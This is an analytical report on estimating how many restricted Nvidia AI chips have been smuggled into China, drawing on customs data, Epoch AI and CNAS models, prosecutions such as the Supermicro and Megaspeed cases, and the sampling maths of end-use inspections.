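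The chart of American exports, by contrast, leaves out most of the trade. Asian factories assemble most AI servers, using chips made in Taiwan, so the servers can reach Malaysia without entering the United States. C4ADS cites imports of $4.6 billion by one Singapore company, Megaspeed, between 2022 and 2025. Spread evenly over four years, that is about $96 million a month, nearly five times what the United States exported to Malaysia under its GPU code in January 2025.

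### Telling diversion from an AI boom

Taiwan's export data are a better source, and they show a sharp rise in GPU shipments to Malaysia. According to TrendForce, Malaysia imported $6.45 billion of GPUs from Taiwan in the first four months of 2025, compared with $4.88 billion in all of 2024. Nvidia's accounts don't show where those chips ended up, because the company reports revenue by the customer's billing address.

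To judge whether a jump is suspicious, an analyst needs a baseline, which is an estimate of what trade would have been without diversion. A simple baseline is last year's level multiplied by the growth of some comparable trade. Malaysia's imports averaged about $0.4 billion a month in 2024 and $1.6 billion a month in early 2025. The table shows how much of that $1.6 billion remains unexplained under three growth rates.

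| Growth rate borrowed from | Expected per month | Unexplained per month |
|---|---|---|
| All Malaysian imports, 2025 (+6.2%) | $0.4 billion | $1.2 billion |
| All Taiwanese exports, January to August 2026 (+44%) | $0.6 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Mexico's server imports from Taiwan, first half of 2026 (3.8 times the 2025 rate) | $1.5 billion | $0.1 billion |

The first rate comes from DOSM (2026), Malaysia's statistics department, and the second from Business Today's *Taiwan’s Surging Exports Spillover To Malaysia’s E&E Sector* (2026). The third uses figures from S&P Global (2026), which puts Mexico's imports of Taiwanese servers at $28.4 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with $15.1 billion in all of 2025.

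None of these comparisons is ideal, since two of them use growth from a later year and Mexico's figures cover servers rather than GPUs. But whether Malaysia's imports need a special explanation depends on the baseline. They look extraordinary compared with ordinary trade, but like part of the AI boom compared with Mexico's figures, where the servers mostly meet North American demand. A good baseline would use the same product code and the same months for several countries that are building data centres and have little known smuggling.

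The next step is to decide how large a deviation deserves attention. An analyst can fit the baseline to the months before a rule, measure how far it usually misses, and flag only later months where it misses by much more. Running the same procedure on laptop trade is a useful check. If it flags laptops too, the cause is probably something other than AI chips.

Once a month stands out, the analyst has to rule out innocent causes:

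- **Stockpiling.** Tom's Hardware points out that buyers in March 2025 had reason to hurry, because the AI Diffusion Rule, a planned set of worldwide limits on AI chip exports, was due to take effect on 15 May. A rush of this kind should reverse soon after the deadline.
- **Assembly.** A country that builds servers from imported parts should export many of them to countries other than China.
- **Data centres.** Servers that stay need buildings, electricity and cooling. If imports far exceed what the country's data centres could power, some of the hardware has gone elsewhere or is sitting in a warehouse.

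In *Pattern Recognition of Artificial Intelligence Hardware in Global Trade Data*, Ramli tries to automate the check on data centres by comparing the value of a country's chip imports with the weight of its cooling equipment imports. The idea is sensible but poorly executed, because the chip code leaves out complete servers and the cooling code includes much industrial equipment unrelated to data centres. Southeast Asian countries show high chip values and little cooling weight. Ramli attributes this to factories that package chips, but the measure can't distinguish chips imported for packaging from chips smuggled through a country.

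A more direct check is whether Malaysia's exports to China and Hong Kong rise a few weeks or months after its imports from Taiwan, as they should if Malaysia is passing servers on. China's $405 million of server imports from Malaysia in December 2024 matches Malaysia's average monthly GPU imports from Taiwan that year, but this is weak evidence of re-export because one figure is for a single month, the other is an annual average, and they may cover different product codes. Customs totals also count goods at full value each time they cross a border, as Tom's Hardware notes of China's chip exports, so adding Malaysia's imports to its exports would count the same chips twice.

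Even if data centres convincingly explain Malaysia's server imports, Chinese companies may be using those servers. Tom's Hardware cites media reports that Chinese companies are the main customers of Malaysian cloud data centres. A server that stays in Malaysia and serves a Chinese company has not been smuggled, but its capacity counts towards China's total as rented compute.

### Individual shipment records

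Commercial databases provide records of individual shipments for some countries. These records often describe the goods, sometimes down to the chip model, which avoids the problem of mixed codes. C4ADS used such records to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. All Eyes on Wagner (2025), an investigative group, found six shipments of A100s and H100s worth $642,060, bound for two Chinese companies through Vietnam and Malaysia. In an earlier investigation with the New York Times, C4ADS found a Vietnamese company that appeared to import servers from Taiwan marked as containing restricted chips and to send similar hardware on.

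This is the best trade evidence that particular routes exist, but it reveals very little about their size. The 50 shipments were worth about $13.4 million, or some 440 chips at $30,000 each, while the low end of Epoch AI's smuggling estimate is 290,000 H100 equivalents. C4ADS counted only chips named explicitly in the documents, and considers its totals almost certainly too low. A search for "H100" will miss a shipment declared as "computer parts", so the method mostly catches smugglers who are careless or see no need to hide.

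### Statistical studies of the controls

Economists have also looked for the effect of the controls across whole categories of trade, but the broadest totals show almost none. McKinsey's *Exploring export controls* finds that American exports of chips, chip materials and chipmaking equipment to China stayed at around $16 billion in 2023 and 2024. The controls cover only a narrow set of products, so sales of the other products in these totals hide the change.

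*Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a working paper from the European Commission's research centre, uses a finer method. It follows 32 six-digit codes from January 2017 to August 2024 and makes three comparisons at once: before and after each rule, restricted codes against unrestricted ones, and exports to China against exports elsewhere. A worldwide chip shortage, for example, would affect exports to all destinations and so cancel out.

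They estimate that the controls cut American chip exports to China by about 22 percent, though the result is only weakly significant. Dividing by 5, a standard estimate of how strongly buyers respond to price, they calculate that a 4.3 percent export tax would have had the same effect. That is far too small to reflect a near-ban on H100s, probably because most chips under the mixed codes were never restricted.

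For chipmaking equipment, Bonnet and colleagues find a much larger effect in the opposite direction. Exports to China from the other producing economies were about 66 percent higher than they would have been without the American controls, with increases of 139 percent for the European Union and 65 percent for Japan. Equipment data are more reliable than chip data because several of the codes cover only semiconductor machinery. The size of the effect is less certain, since the increase falls to about 37 percent when they allow for changes in China's demand for each broader category of goods. Some of the increase was probably stockpiling by Chinese buyers who expected the Dutch and Japanese governments to impose their own limits.

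The study finds no clear sign that American chips were being rerouted through Southeast Asia. This is weak evidence against smuggling because the 32 codes it covers leave out 8471.50 and 8473.30, the codes for AI servers and cards. The data also end before Malaysia's surge of 2025, and the study did not trace goods from Southeast Asia on to China. Its one suggestive result on chips is for Singapore, whose exports to China rose by about 37 percent. Singapore both makes chips and trades other countries' chips, so the increase could be lawful.

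### Finer codes and better matching

A code that covers only restricted hardware would help. The American GPU code of January 2024 is more specific than what came before, but it covers bare chips, while most of the trade is in cards and servers. Coyne suggests, using the example of quantum cooling systems, that BIS could ask the US International Trade Commission for more specific codes. But new American codes would apply only at the American border. To track a server from Taiwan to Malaysia and on to China, those countries would need to adopt matching codes too, and the shared six-digit list changes only about once every five years.

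Coyne also proposes matching customs codes more closely to control codes, which requires a table linking the two. No official American table existed, so Deseatnicov, Fukao and colleagues (2024) built their own for *Technological Decoupling Between the U.S. and China*. They tried matching by hand, adapting a table from the German authorities, and using language models to find descriptions with similar meanings. Depending on the method, 18 to 43 percent of American exports fell under codes that matched a controlled item.

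Even the lowest of these figures greatly overstates what the controls restrict. Deseatnicov and colleagues cite BIS figures showing that only 0.72 percent of American exports to China in 2022 were shipped under a BIS licence. Many items on the control list can be sold to a given buyer without a licence, and many goods that share a code with a controlled item are not controlled at all. The study found no drop in exports of controlled products to China between 2017 and 2021, but it could easily have missed one with codes this broad, and its data end before the first AI chip rules.

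Matching will stay imprecise as long as customs codes don't distinguish products by performance. A code for servers containing chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more would follow the main control much more closely, and customs officers could check it against the model number. But it would also give smugglers a new reason to declare restricted servers under the code for ordinary ones, just as unequal furniture taxes encouraged misclassification in China. Customs offices could catch some of these cases by checking value per unit, since a server declared as ordinary but priced like eight H100s would stand out.

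## Estimating smuggling from known cases and sellers

Researchers can't count smuggled chips from customs data, so they start from the smuggling that prosecutors and journalists have uncovered and estimate how much went undetected. Epoch AI's April 2026 model, the source of the 660,000 H100e figure used earlier, is the most detailed public example.

Epoch AI's model estimates the total in two ways. A smuggled chip has to leave the lawful supply chain, usually through a buyer in a third country, and someone then has to sell it or hand it over to a user in China. The model estimates how many chips leave the supply chain by using cases of diversion. It estimates how many reach users in China by using sellers on the grey market, the trade inside China in chips that left their lawful supply chain in breach of US rules. Nearly every smuggled chip should be counted in both estimates, so the two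 should be close.

### The alleged cases

Epoch AI collected twelve cases of diverted or missing chips from 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts known to have failed.

| Case | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro employees | 80,000 | 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 |
| Ten smaller cases | 28,600 | 28,300 |
| Total as published (rounded inputs) | 157,000 | 282,000 |

Two of the twelve cases make up about 90 percent of the computing power. The other ten range from a student with six A100s to a company with about 10,000 H100s.

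Neither of the large entries counts chips that anyone has seen in China. The charges in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* concern $2.5 billion of servers sold to a pass-through company, but according to Epoch AI, prosecutors specified only $510 million of servers as having reached China. The Megaspeed entry is the difference between the number of GPUs the company imported, at least 136,000, and the about 86,000 that Nvidia found in the company's data centres.

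### From cases to a total

In its simplest form, the diversion estimate is:

total = alleged cases × reporting accuracy ÷ share detected

Reporting accuracy is the fraction of the alleged volume that really was smuggled, which Epoch AI puts at 80 percent, with a range of 61 to 94. The share detected is the fraction of all diverted computing power that has come to light. With 282,000 H100e of cases and 80 percent accuracy, about 226,000 H100e remain to be divided by the share detected:

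| Share detected | Estimated total (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.26 million |
| 25% | 902,000 |
| 80% | 282,000 |

In the last row, the two adjustments cancel out. The table also shows that the total changes more if the true share is below the assumed 25 percent than if it is above. A true share of 10 percent would raise the total by about 1.35 million, while one of 80 percent would lower it by 620,000.

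Epoch AI gives two different 90 percent ranges for this input, 10 to 80 percent with a median of 25 percent in the main text, and 10 to 60 percent with a median of 24.5 percent in a note. The difference hardly changes the central estimate, but it does change the low end, since a share of 60 percent gives 376,000 in this calculation.

The middle row is far above Epoch AI's published median of 530,000 for diversion, mostly because the simple sum leaves out Epoch AI's discounts. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion of Supermicro servers went to China, as did between none and all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips. The midpoints of these ranges are about 106,000 H100e for Supermicro and 56,000 for Megaspeed. Using them lowers the total for the whole list to about 190,000, and the same sum at 25 percent then gives roughly 610,000.

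That still leaves a gap of 80,000. The 530,000 figure implies that the listed cases total about 166,000 H100e after discounting, so the model probably discounts some of them more steeply than a midpoint would.

### What a Monte Carlo simulation adds

The simple sum needs a single number for each input, but nobody knows the correct numbers. In a Monte Carlo simulation, the researcher instead gives each input a range, with some values more likely than others. A computer draws a random value for each input, calculates the total, and repeats the process. One run might use 85 percent accuracy and 15 percent detection, and the next might use 70 percent accuracy and 40 percent detection. ChinaTalk's smuggling simulation did 200,000 runs.

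The median is the middle result when the results are sorted from smallest to largest, and the 90 percent range covers the central 90 percent of them. The runs only work out what the researcher's assumptions imply when combined, and they add no evidence about smuggling. If investigators have found only 3 percent of the trade, a model that almost never draws a value below 10 percent for that share will produce an estimate that is too low, however many times it is run.

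### Counting sellers

The resale side uses a different sum:

total = number of sellers × chips per seller ÷ share of trade that goes through sellers

Grunewald and Fist (2025) developed the first two parts in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Their seller count starts from a July 2024 Wall Street Journal investigation, which found about 70 distributors advertising restricted Nvidia chips online and made direct contact with 25. Their own searches turned up a similar number. Some of these sellers may have had no chips or may have run several shops each, and large dealers may not advertise at all. Grunewald and Fist therefore use a range of 38 to 150, roughly half to double the number found.

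The estimate uses a range of 17 to 1,000 chips a month per seller, or 204 to 12,000 a year. For such a lopsided range, the geometric mean (the square root of the two ends multiplied together) is a better midpoint than the average. This method gives about 75 sellers and 1,565 chips a year each, for a total of about 118,000 chips a year.

Epoch AI keeps these ranges for 2024. For 2025, it widens the range for the number of sellers to between 20 and 200 because fewer journalists counted them that year. It also allows for much larger sellers between April and July 2025, when the US government had stopped sales of the H20. The Financial Times reported that one reseller sold nearly $400 million of chips in that period.

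Epoch AI also changes how volumes vary between sellers, letting sellers differ from one another but share good and bad years. Drawing one volume per run and applying it to every seller would make the final range too wide, because a single high draw would inflate the whole market. The range would be too narrow if each seller got a separate draw, since the high and low draws would cancel out.

Finally, Epoch AI assumes that 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through sellers whom a reporter could find, with a range of 57 to 96 percent. Dividing the 118,000 chips above by 0.82 gives 144,000. The percentage is high partly because selling these chips is legal inside China, so sellers can look for customers fairly openly. Every known diversion case also involved middlemen, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a company that smuggled chips for its own use would be harder to discover.

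Volume per seller is the least certain input. The news reports that Grunewald and Fist collected suggest an average of about 200 chips per seller per year, which is the bottom of their range. Seventy sellers at that rate would move 14,000 chips, a tenth of the published estimate. Grunewald and Fist assume a higher volume because reporters also found single orders of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips. They acknowledge that reporters are more likely to hear about large orders, which would make a typical seller's volume look too high, but the most professional smugglers may also be the best at avoiding reporters.

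The figure of 14,000 chips is probably too low. In written testimony to the House science committee, Gregory Allen described interviews by The Information with members of eight smuggling networks. Each network showed evidence of H100 deals worth more than $100 million. One smuggled order of 2,400 H100s cost $120 million, or $50,000 a chip. At that price, the eight networks together handled at least 16,000 chips. This supports the idea that a few large sellers dominate, but the total is still far below 140,000.

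Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese websites in December 2024 and found 57 listings for restricted servers and 75 for individual cards. Sellers who gave their stock had an average of about 1,200 GPUs in the first group and 400 in the second:

57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400 = 98,400

The stock figures seem to be weak support for a six-figure total because they came from only one of the sites, some listings were probably fake, and several brokers may have advertised the same chips. Grunewald and Fist treat the listings mainly as proof that a market exists, which seems right.

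### Combining the two sides

| Estimate | Median (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Resale | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Epoch AI combines the two estimates by averaging a draw from each, giving diversion more weight because it rests on specific quantities in indictments. The combined median is still closer to the resale figure, because both estimates have a long tail of very high values, and a very high draw raises the average by more than a low one can lower it.

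Averaging also narrows the range, because the average is very low only when both draws are low in the same run, which seldom happens if they are independent. A rough reconstruction with independent draws and 60 percent of the weight on diversion gives a median of about 670,000 and a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million, almost exactly the published result. Epoch AI therefore seems to treat the errors in the two estimates as independent.

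The two estimates probably aren't independent. They rely on much of the same journalism, and five of the twelve diversion cases also appear in the resale evidence. If reporters exaggerate the trade, or miss most of it, both estimates will be wrong in the same direction. If each run used one estimate or the other instead of averaging them, the range would be about 200,000 to 2 million. This range better reflects the uncertainty when the two methods share so much evidence, and the central estimate stays at roughly 600,000.

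### How the published estimates compare

Epoch AI compared its results with those of Grunewald and Fist for 2024 and ChinaTalk for 2025. All figures are in thousands, with 90 percent ranges in brackets.

| Year and estimate | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, Grunewald and Fist | 136 (17 to 772) | 103 (13 to 599) |
| 2024, Epoch AI | 169 (66 to 440) | 159 (64 to 419) |
| 2025, ChinaTalk | 216 (123 to 388) | 312 (176 to 565) |
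| 2025, Epoch AI | 280 (110 to 751) | 480 (189 to 1,289) |

Epoch AI's estimate of the number of smuggled chips is higher than the CNAS estimate by 24 percent for 2024 and 30 percent for 2025. Measured in H100 equivalents (H100e), it is 54 percent higher in both years, because Epoch AI assumes that smugglers carried better chips. For 2024, it assumes about 83 percent were H100s or H200s, compared with about 67 percent in the CNAS model, which includes a larger share of older A100s. For 2025, it assumes a roughly even split between H100s and the newer B200s and B300s. A B200 counts as about 2.5 H100e, so the mix of chip types matters nearly as much as the number of chips.

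ChinaTalk's cumulative total of 452,000 H100e differs from the sum of the first and third rows because it counts the 140,000 chips in the CNAS estimate as 140,000 H100e, whereas Epoch AI converts them to 103,000 H100e.

The importance of smuggled chips also depends on what they are used for. Grunewald and Fist estimate that smuggled chips supplied 10 percent of the capacity for training models that China acquired in 2024, but only 6 percent of the capacity for running them. The shares differ because they expect an H20 to reach 80 percent of its rated speed when running models, and an H100 only 12 percent. Their ranges are very wide, at 1 to 40 percent for training and 1 to 30 percent for running.

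These estimates share sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent estimates would be. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS and ran a similar simulation for 2025. The resale side of Epoch AI's estimate uses the CNAS ranges, and both Erich Grunewald and ChinaTalk's Aqib Zakaria commented on Epoch AI's report. A mistake in the CNAS figure for volume per seller would affect all three estimates.

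Older forecasts were far below later estimates. In *AI chip smuggling into China*, Grunewald and Aird (2023) expected smugglers to bring in 5,500 advanced chips in 2025 if they tried to work on a large scale and met no new countermeasures. Both estimates for 2025 in the table are above the forecast's 95 percent range of 150 to 200,000 chips. In October 2023, Grunewald and Fist gave even odds that smugglers would move more than 12,500 chips in 2024. They later estimated that the number was 140,000.

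The early forecasts were almost certainly much too low, even though their ranges looked generous at the time. The alleged cases alone involve 157,000 chips. The later figures can't strictly prove the forecasts wrong, because they are estimates too.

The 2025 CNAS model also seems to have given too little weight to large operations. In its second smuggling route, one to ten cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia each order 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and pass on 40 to 99 percent of them. Grunewald and Fist gave only a 20 percent chance that this route operated alongside small sellers in 2024, a 75 percent chance that small sellers operated alone, and a 5 percent chance that the whole framework was wrong. Large buyers abroad have since dominated the list of alleged cases.

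### Where the detection rate comes from

Nobody has measured what share of chip smuggling is detected. Epoch AI's median estimate of 25 percent draws on estimated detection rates of about 25 percent for tax evasion and 33 percent for corporate fraud. Epoch considers these better comparisons than drug smuggling because an investigator who catches a repeat offender can trace earlier sales through the accounts, even if the goods are gone.

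The comparison with tax may be too favourable. A tax office knows who most of its taxpayers are and gets a return from them every year, while BIS has no list of who owns restricted chips abroad. Grunewald and Fist counted six BIS export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, and reported that the bureau had only two in-house Mandarin speakers in May 2024. Its enforcement budget that year was $55 million.

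The model needs the share of smuggled computing power that investigators detect, which may differ greatly from the share of schemes they detect. In a hypothetical example, two large schemes move 100,000 chips each and 100 small ones move 1,000 each. If investigators find both large schemes and ten small ones, they have found 12 percent of the schemes but 70 percent of the chips. Large schemes leave more paperwork and involve more people, so the share of computing power detected could well be above 25 percent.

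The resale estimate doesn't use a detection rate, so in principle it could be used to check one, but its range is too wide to narrow the rate much. After all its discounts, Epoch AI's list of cases comes to about 133,000 H100e, which is 19 percent of the resale median and anywhere from 6 to 58 percent across the resale range.

### What capture-recapture would need

A better way to find the detected share is capture-recapture, which infers a total from the overlap between independent lists. Biologists use it to count fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later check how many fish in a second catch carry marks:

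total = size of first list × size of second list ÷ number on both

Suppose prosecutors have traced 2,000 smuggled servers. Researchers separately record the serial numbers of 500 smuggled servers in Chinese data centres and find that 100 of them are among the 2,000. Since prosecutors had already traced a fifth of the researchers' sample, they have probably traced about a fifth of all smuggled servers, which would put the total at about 10,000. This method would replace the detection rate borrowed from tax and fraud with a measured one.

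Matching cases across the two lists would require serial numbers on both, but the public evidence consists mostly of model names, dollar amounts and brokers' first names. Even serial numbers can be unreliable because, according to Allen, smugglers have copied them onto other servers to pass inspections.

The two lists must also be independent and cover the same period. If prosecutors follow up newspaper stories, the overlap will be too large and the estimated total too low. If one list covers only small online sellers and the other only large cloud companies, the overlap will be too small and the total too high. Comparing three or more lists helps reveal such dependence, but each list needs its own source.

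The error also depends on the number of matches. It is roughly 10 percent with 100 independent matches and about 50 percent with four. But servers travel in batches, so 100 matches from a single shipment are closer to one observation than to 100.

The overlap between two existing records of smuggled chips can't yet be measured with any precision. The Financial Times found more than $1 billion of smuggled chips on sale in China between April and July 2025, which Epoch AI converts to about 24,000 chips. Prosecutors traced $510 million of Supermicro servers to China in April and May, which would be about 16,000 chips at the average price in that case. The two records probably include some of the same machines, since the newspaper repeatedly mentioned Supermicro servers, but it also found Dell and Asus products. Without serial numbers, the servers in the prosecutors' case could account for anything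 from almost none to two-thirds of the chips the newspaper found, a range nearly as wide as the one Epoch AI assumes for detection.

The restricted chips that C4ADS found in Chinese university purchases from July 2025 to January 2026 would make a good second list, because procurement records are independent of smuggling investigations. But the list would contain only 56 chips. If known cases cover 25 percent of smuggled chips, about 14 of the 56 should trace back to those cases, and those 14 may have come from just a few shipments.

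Governments could build larger lists. Grunewald and Fist propose a rule that would require owners who move or sell more than 100 restricted chips abroad within three months to report the serial numbers. With those reports and even a modest sample of chips found in China, governments could make a real capture-recapture estimate.

### Do more indictments mean more smuggling?

The volume of known cases is the volume smuggled multiplied by the share detected, so it can rise because of more smuggling or better detection. Both probably increased in 2025. Smugglers had more to gain once the H20 ban began in April and the B200 was available. Enforcement also grew. Fortune (2026) reported in May that BIS had announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over chip smuggling to China in twelve months.

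A model with a fixed detection rate can overestimate smuggling when policing improves. At 25 percent detection, the simple sum gives about 450,000 H100e without the Supermicro case and 902,000 with it. But the chips had moved long before the charges, and the lower estimate already counted some of them in its allowance for undetected smuggling. An analyst who learns of a big new case should raise the number of known chips and also consider raising the share detected. These estimates are sensitive to single cases. The Supermicro news alone raised the 2025 median in ChinaTalk's model from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

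Dating cases by when the chips moved rather than when prosecutors filed charges would remove some of the confusion and show that data for the latest years are incomplete. BIS put a hold on shipments to the pass-through company in the Supermicro case long before the public learned of it, and similar investigations may be under way now.

Repeating the same search every year would help more. Grunewald and Fist's count of online listings could serve as a baseline, because it doesn't depend on how many investigators BIS employs. But listings might fall only because sellers had moved to private channels.

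Epoch AI's yearly figures are not enough to show whether smuggling is rising. Its estimate triples between 2024 and 2025 when measured in H100 equivalents (H100e) but grows by only two-thirds in number of chips, and part of that growth comes from its assumption that sellers could be larger during the H20 ban. Within 2024, it splits the total across quarters in line with Nvidia's H100 production one quarter earlier, so the rise over that year is also assumed.

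### Evidence since April 2026

A new indictment alleges a link between the two largest entries in Epoch AI's list, the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases. Epoch AI had treated them as separate because earlier reports indicated that Megaspeed bought from Nvidia and another server maker. *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that on 8 December 2026 prosecutors added a defendant to the Supermicro case who, they allege, financed servers for Megaspeed and its customers and arranged the servers' shipment to China.

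If all of Megaspeed's missing chips were also in the Supermicro total, the list's total would fall from 282,000 to 171,000 H100e, and the simple sum at 25 percent would fall from 902,000 to about 550,000. But the defendant allegedly used his own companies to hide that orders were for Megaspeed, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). Servers bought that way may never have appeared in Megaspeed's import records, in which case the two entries cover different chips. The charges also make it more likely that Megaspeed's missing chips went to China, which would justify a smaller discount.

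The October 2026 indictment over more than $300 million of servers sent through Malaysia and Singapore matters less. If the servers had the same computing power per dollar as those in the Supermicro case, they would add about 17,000 H100e to the list, or 6 percent of its total. They would count only if they moved before 2026.

Newer overall estimates are close to the old ones. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites more than 450,000 chips for 2024 and 2025, compared with Epoch AI's cumulative 466,000. In November, *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) put smuggled and remotely used chips together at almost half of China's AI compute, compared with 52 percent from ChinaTalk's figures.

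Smuggled chips make up about a third of the AI compute inside China. This matters more for the controls than their share of the world's stock, which is about 3 percent in Epoch AI's median estimate. Nvidia's description of smuggling as "a drop in the bucket", reported in Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, may be fair from the company's point of view because the global share is small.

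Customs data are the most useful cross-check because they don't rely on indictments or interviews with sellers. According to Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would produce a gap like this, but lawful shipments could explain part of it, since Malaysia may record a server shipped through Hong Kong as an export to Hong Kong while China records it as an import from Malaysia.

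At the prices in Epoch AI's case list, $3 billion would buy about 120,000 to 170,000 H100 equivalents, or 18 to 26 percent of Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute. That median looks right if about a fifth of the smuggling went through Malaysia. If most of it did, the total would be near or below the bottom of Epoch AI's range, unless many smuggled servers also entered China under false descriptions.

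## Checking where chips are after export

Customs totals and lists of known cases can help estimate how many chips have been diverted, but they can't show whether a particular server is still at the address on its export papers. To check that, officials can visit the site, auditors can compare the number of chips delivered with the number on hand, or a computer can send the chip a signal and time the reply. The timed signal is potentially the strongest check because it depends least on what the owner chooses to show, but no American law requires it yet.

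### End-use visits

In an end-use check, officials visit or make inquiries to confirm that an exported item is where the exporter declared it would be and is being used as declared. BIS can do a check before it decides on a licence, to see whether the buyer exists and could plausibly use the goods, or after delivery, to see whether the goods arrived and stayed. The officers work from the licence application or export filing, which lists the buyer, address and quantity. Each check covers one site on one day, and the officers report that they found the goods, did not find them, or could not tell whether they were there.

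Officers also need the host government's cooperation. Under a policy it adopted in October 2022, BIS can add a company to its Unverified List if the company's government holds up a check for 60 days, which makes it harder for the company to buy American goods. After another 60 days, BIS can add the company to the Entity List.

Grunewald and Fist counted only six officers to make visits in East, South and Southeast Asia. Worldwide, BIS made roughly 1,000 to 1,500 end-use checks a year in the early 2020s, covering every kind of controlled product. Most shipments of AI chips therefore get no official visit.

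The case of Megaspeed, the Singapore company that rents out Nvidia servers in Southeast Asia, shows that a site visit may change little. According to the US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026), Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. BIS agents and Singaporean officers then inspected the company on site in June 2025 and interviewed its chief executive at the time, Alice Huang. The two departments have not disclosed what the agents found.

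BIS did not put Megaspeed on the Entity List until 23 November 2026, 17 months after the visit (Revell, 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*). In November 2025 alone, Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, according to Malaysian trade records that Bloomberg found (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*).

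The reason for the delay is disputed. The New York Times reported that Commerce halted its inquiry after Nvidia's lawyer intervened (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*). The departments' joint statement, issued partly to correct what they called inaccurate reporting, instead describes a handover in which the Justice Department took the lead in a criminal investigation after the visit.

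Sellers also visit customers' sites, usually for commercial reasons. One broker's order of 2,400 H100s for a Chinese appliance company was large enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia staff to check that the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI lists those chips among its smuggling cases despite the inspection. An engineer checking cables and cooling may have no reason to ask whether the customer is the one named on the export papers.

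### How many chips an inspector has to check

Inspectors can rarely check every chip in a large data centre, but a random sample can be enough. If a share f of the delivered chips is missing, a chip picked at random is present with probability 1 − f, and n such chips are all present with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one missing chip is therefore:

probability of detection = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

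With 1 percent missing and 300 checks, this is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. Larger losses need far fewer checks.

| Share missing | Random checks for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 37% | 7 |

The number of checks needed hardly depends on how many chips the owner has. Three hundred checks work about as well for 136,000 chips as for 10,000. They work slightly better for 1,000, because an inspector who never checks the same chip twice would cover 30% of them. Even six officers could therefore do useful work at a few large sites, if they could freely choose which chips to check.

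A visit most easily goes wrong in the choice of sample. The inspector has to pick serial numbers from the seller's shipping list and then ask to see those machines, because a sample picked from the machines in the room cannot show that any are missing.

Chips travel in servers that hold eight each, and a smuggler would normally take the whole server. Checking 300 chips in 38 servers therefore amounts to only 38 independent checks, and the chance of noticing a 1 percent loss drops from 95 percent to about 32 percent. To keep the 95 percent chance, the inspector should check one chip in each of 300 servers, which takes longer.

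A single missing chip proves little, since it may be away for repair. Its value is that it justifies a full count.

### When the inspected servers are not the shipped ones

The formula assumes that an inspector who looks for a missing server will notice that it is missing. The alleged Supermicro scheme suggests that the inspector might not. In March 2026, prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker and two others. The prosecutors allege that most of the $2.5 billion of servers sold to the pass-through company went on to China through brokers, and that inspectors saw equipment other than what Supermicro had shipped. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

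If more than half of the servers were gone, five honest random checks would have had at least a 97 percent chance of revealing it. But suppose that an inspector recognises a substitute only with probability d. The formula becomes:

probability of detection = 1 − (1 − f × d)ⁿ

If every substitute passes inspection, the chance of detection is 0 no matter how many servers the inspector checks. If one in ten fails, 300 checks have only a 26 percent chance of detecting a 1 percent loss. Better inspection therefore matters more than a larger sample when someone is trying to deceive the inspector.

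A label or serial number on a case is weak evidence of what is inside. An inspector can learn more by having the server run a known calculation, which a dummy could not complete, or by verifying each chip's identity with a secret key the manufacturer built into it. Both tests require a working machine, so they don't help with servers the owner says are still in storage.

Another clue is whether the buyer can house and run the servers, which inspectors can check before the sale. According to the indictment that Epoch AI cites, the pass-through company could not house or run all the servers it was ordering. An eight-chip Nvidia Blackwell server can draw about 14 kilowatts, so a buyer of several thousand servers needs tens of megawatts and should be able to show a contract for the power.

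### Comparing deliveries with inventory

Reconciliation starts from the total delivered, which also reveals losses at sites that nobody thought to visit:

unaccounted chips = deliveries − recorded departures − chips found

Customs data or the seller's records give the number of chips delivered, and a count on site gives the number found. The difference is the number of chips with no known location.

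For Megaspeed, the imports come from Malaysian and Indonesian customs records, which Bloomberg used in an investigation in December 2025. They show at least 136,000 GPUs between the company's launch in 2023 and November 2025. The count comes from Nvidia, which catalogued equipment equivalent to some 86,000 GPUs across Megaspeed's sites. With no recorded departures:

136,000 − 0 − 86,000 = 50,000

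That is 37 percent of the imports, a large enough share that even seven properly drawn random checks would probably have found a missing chip.

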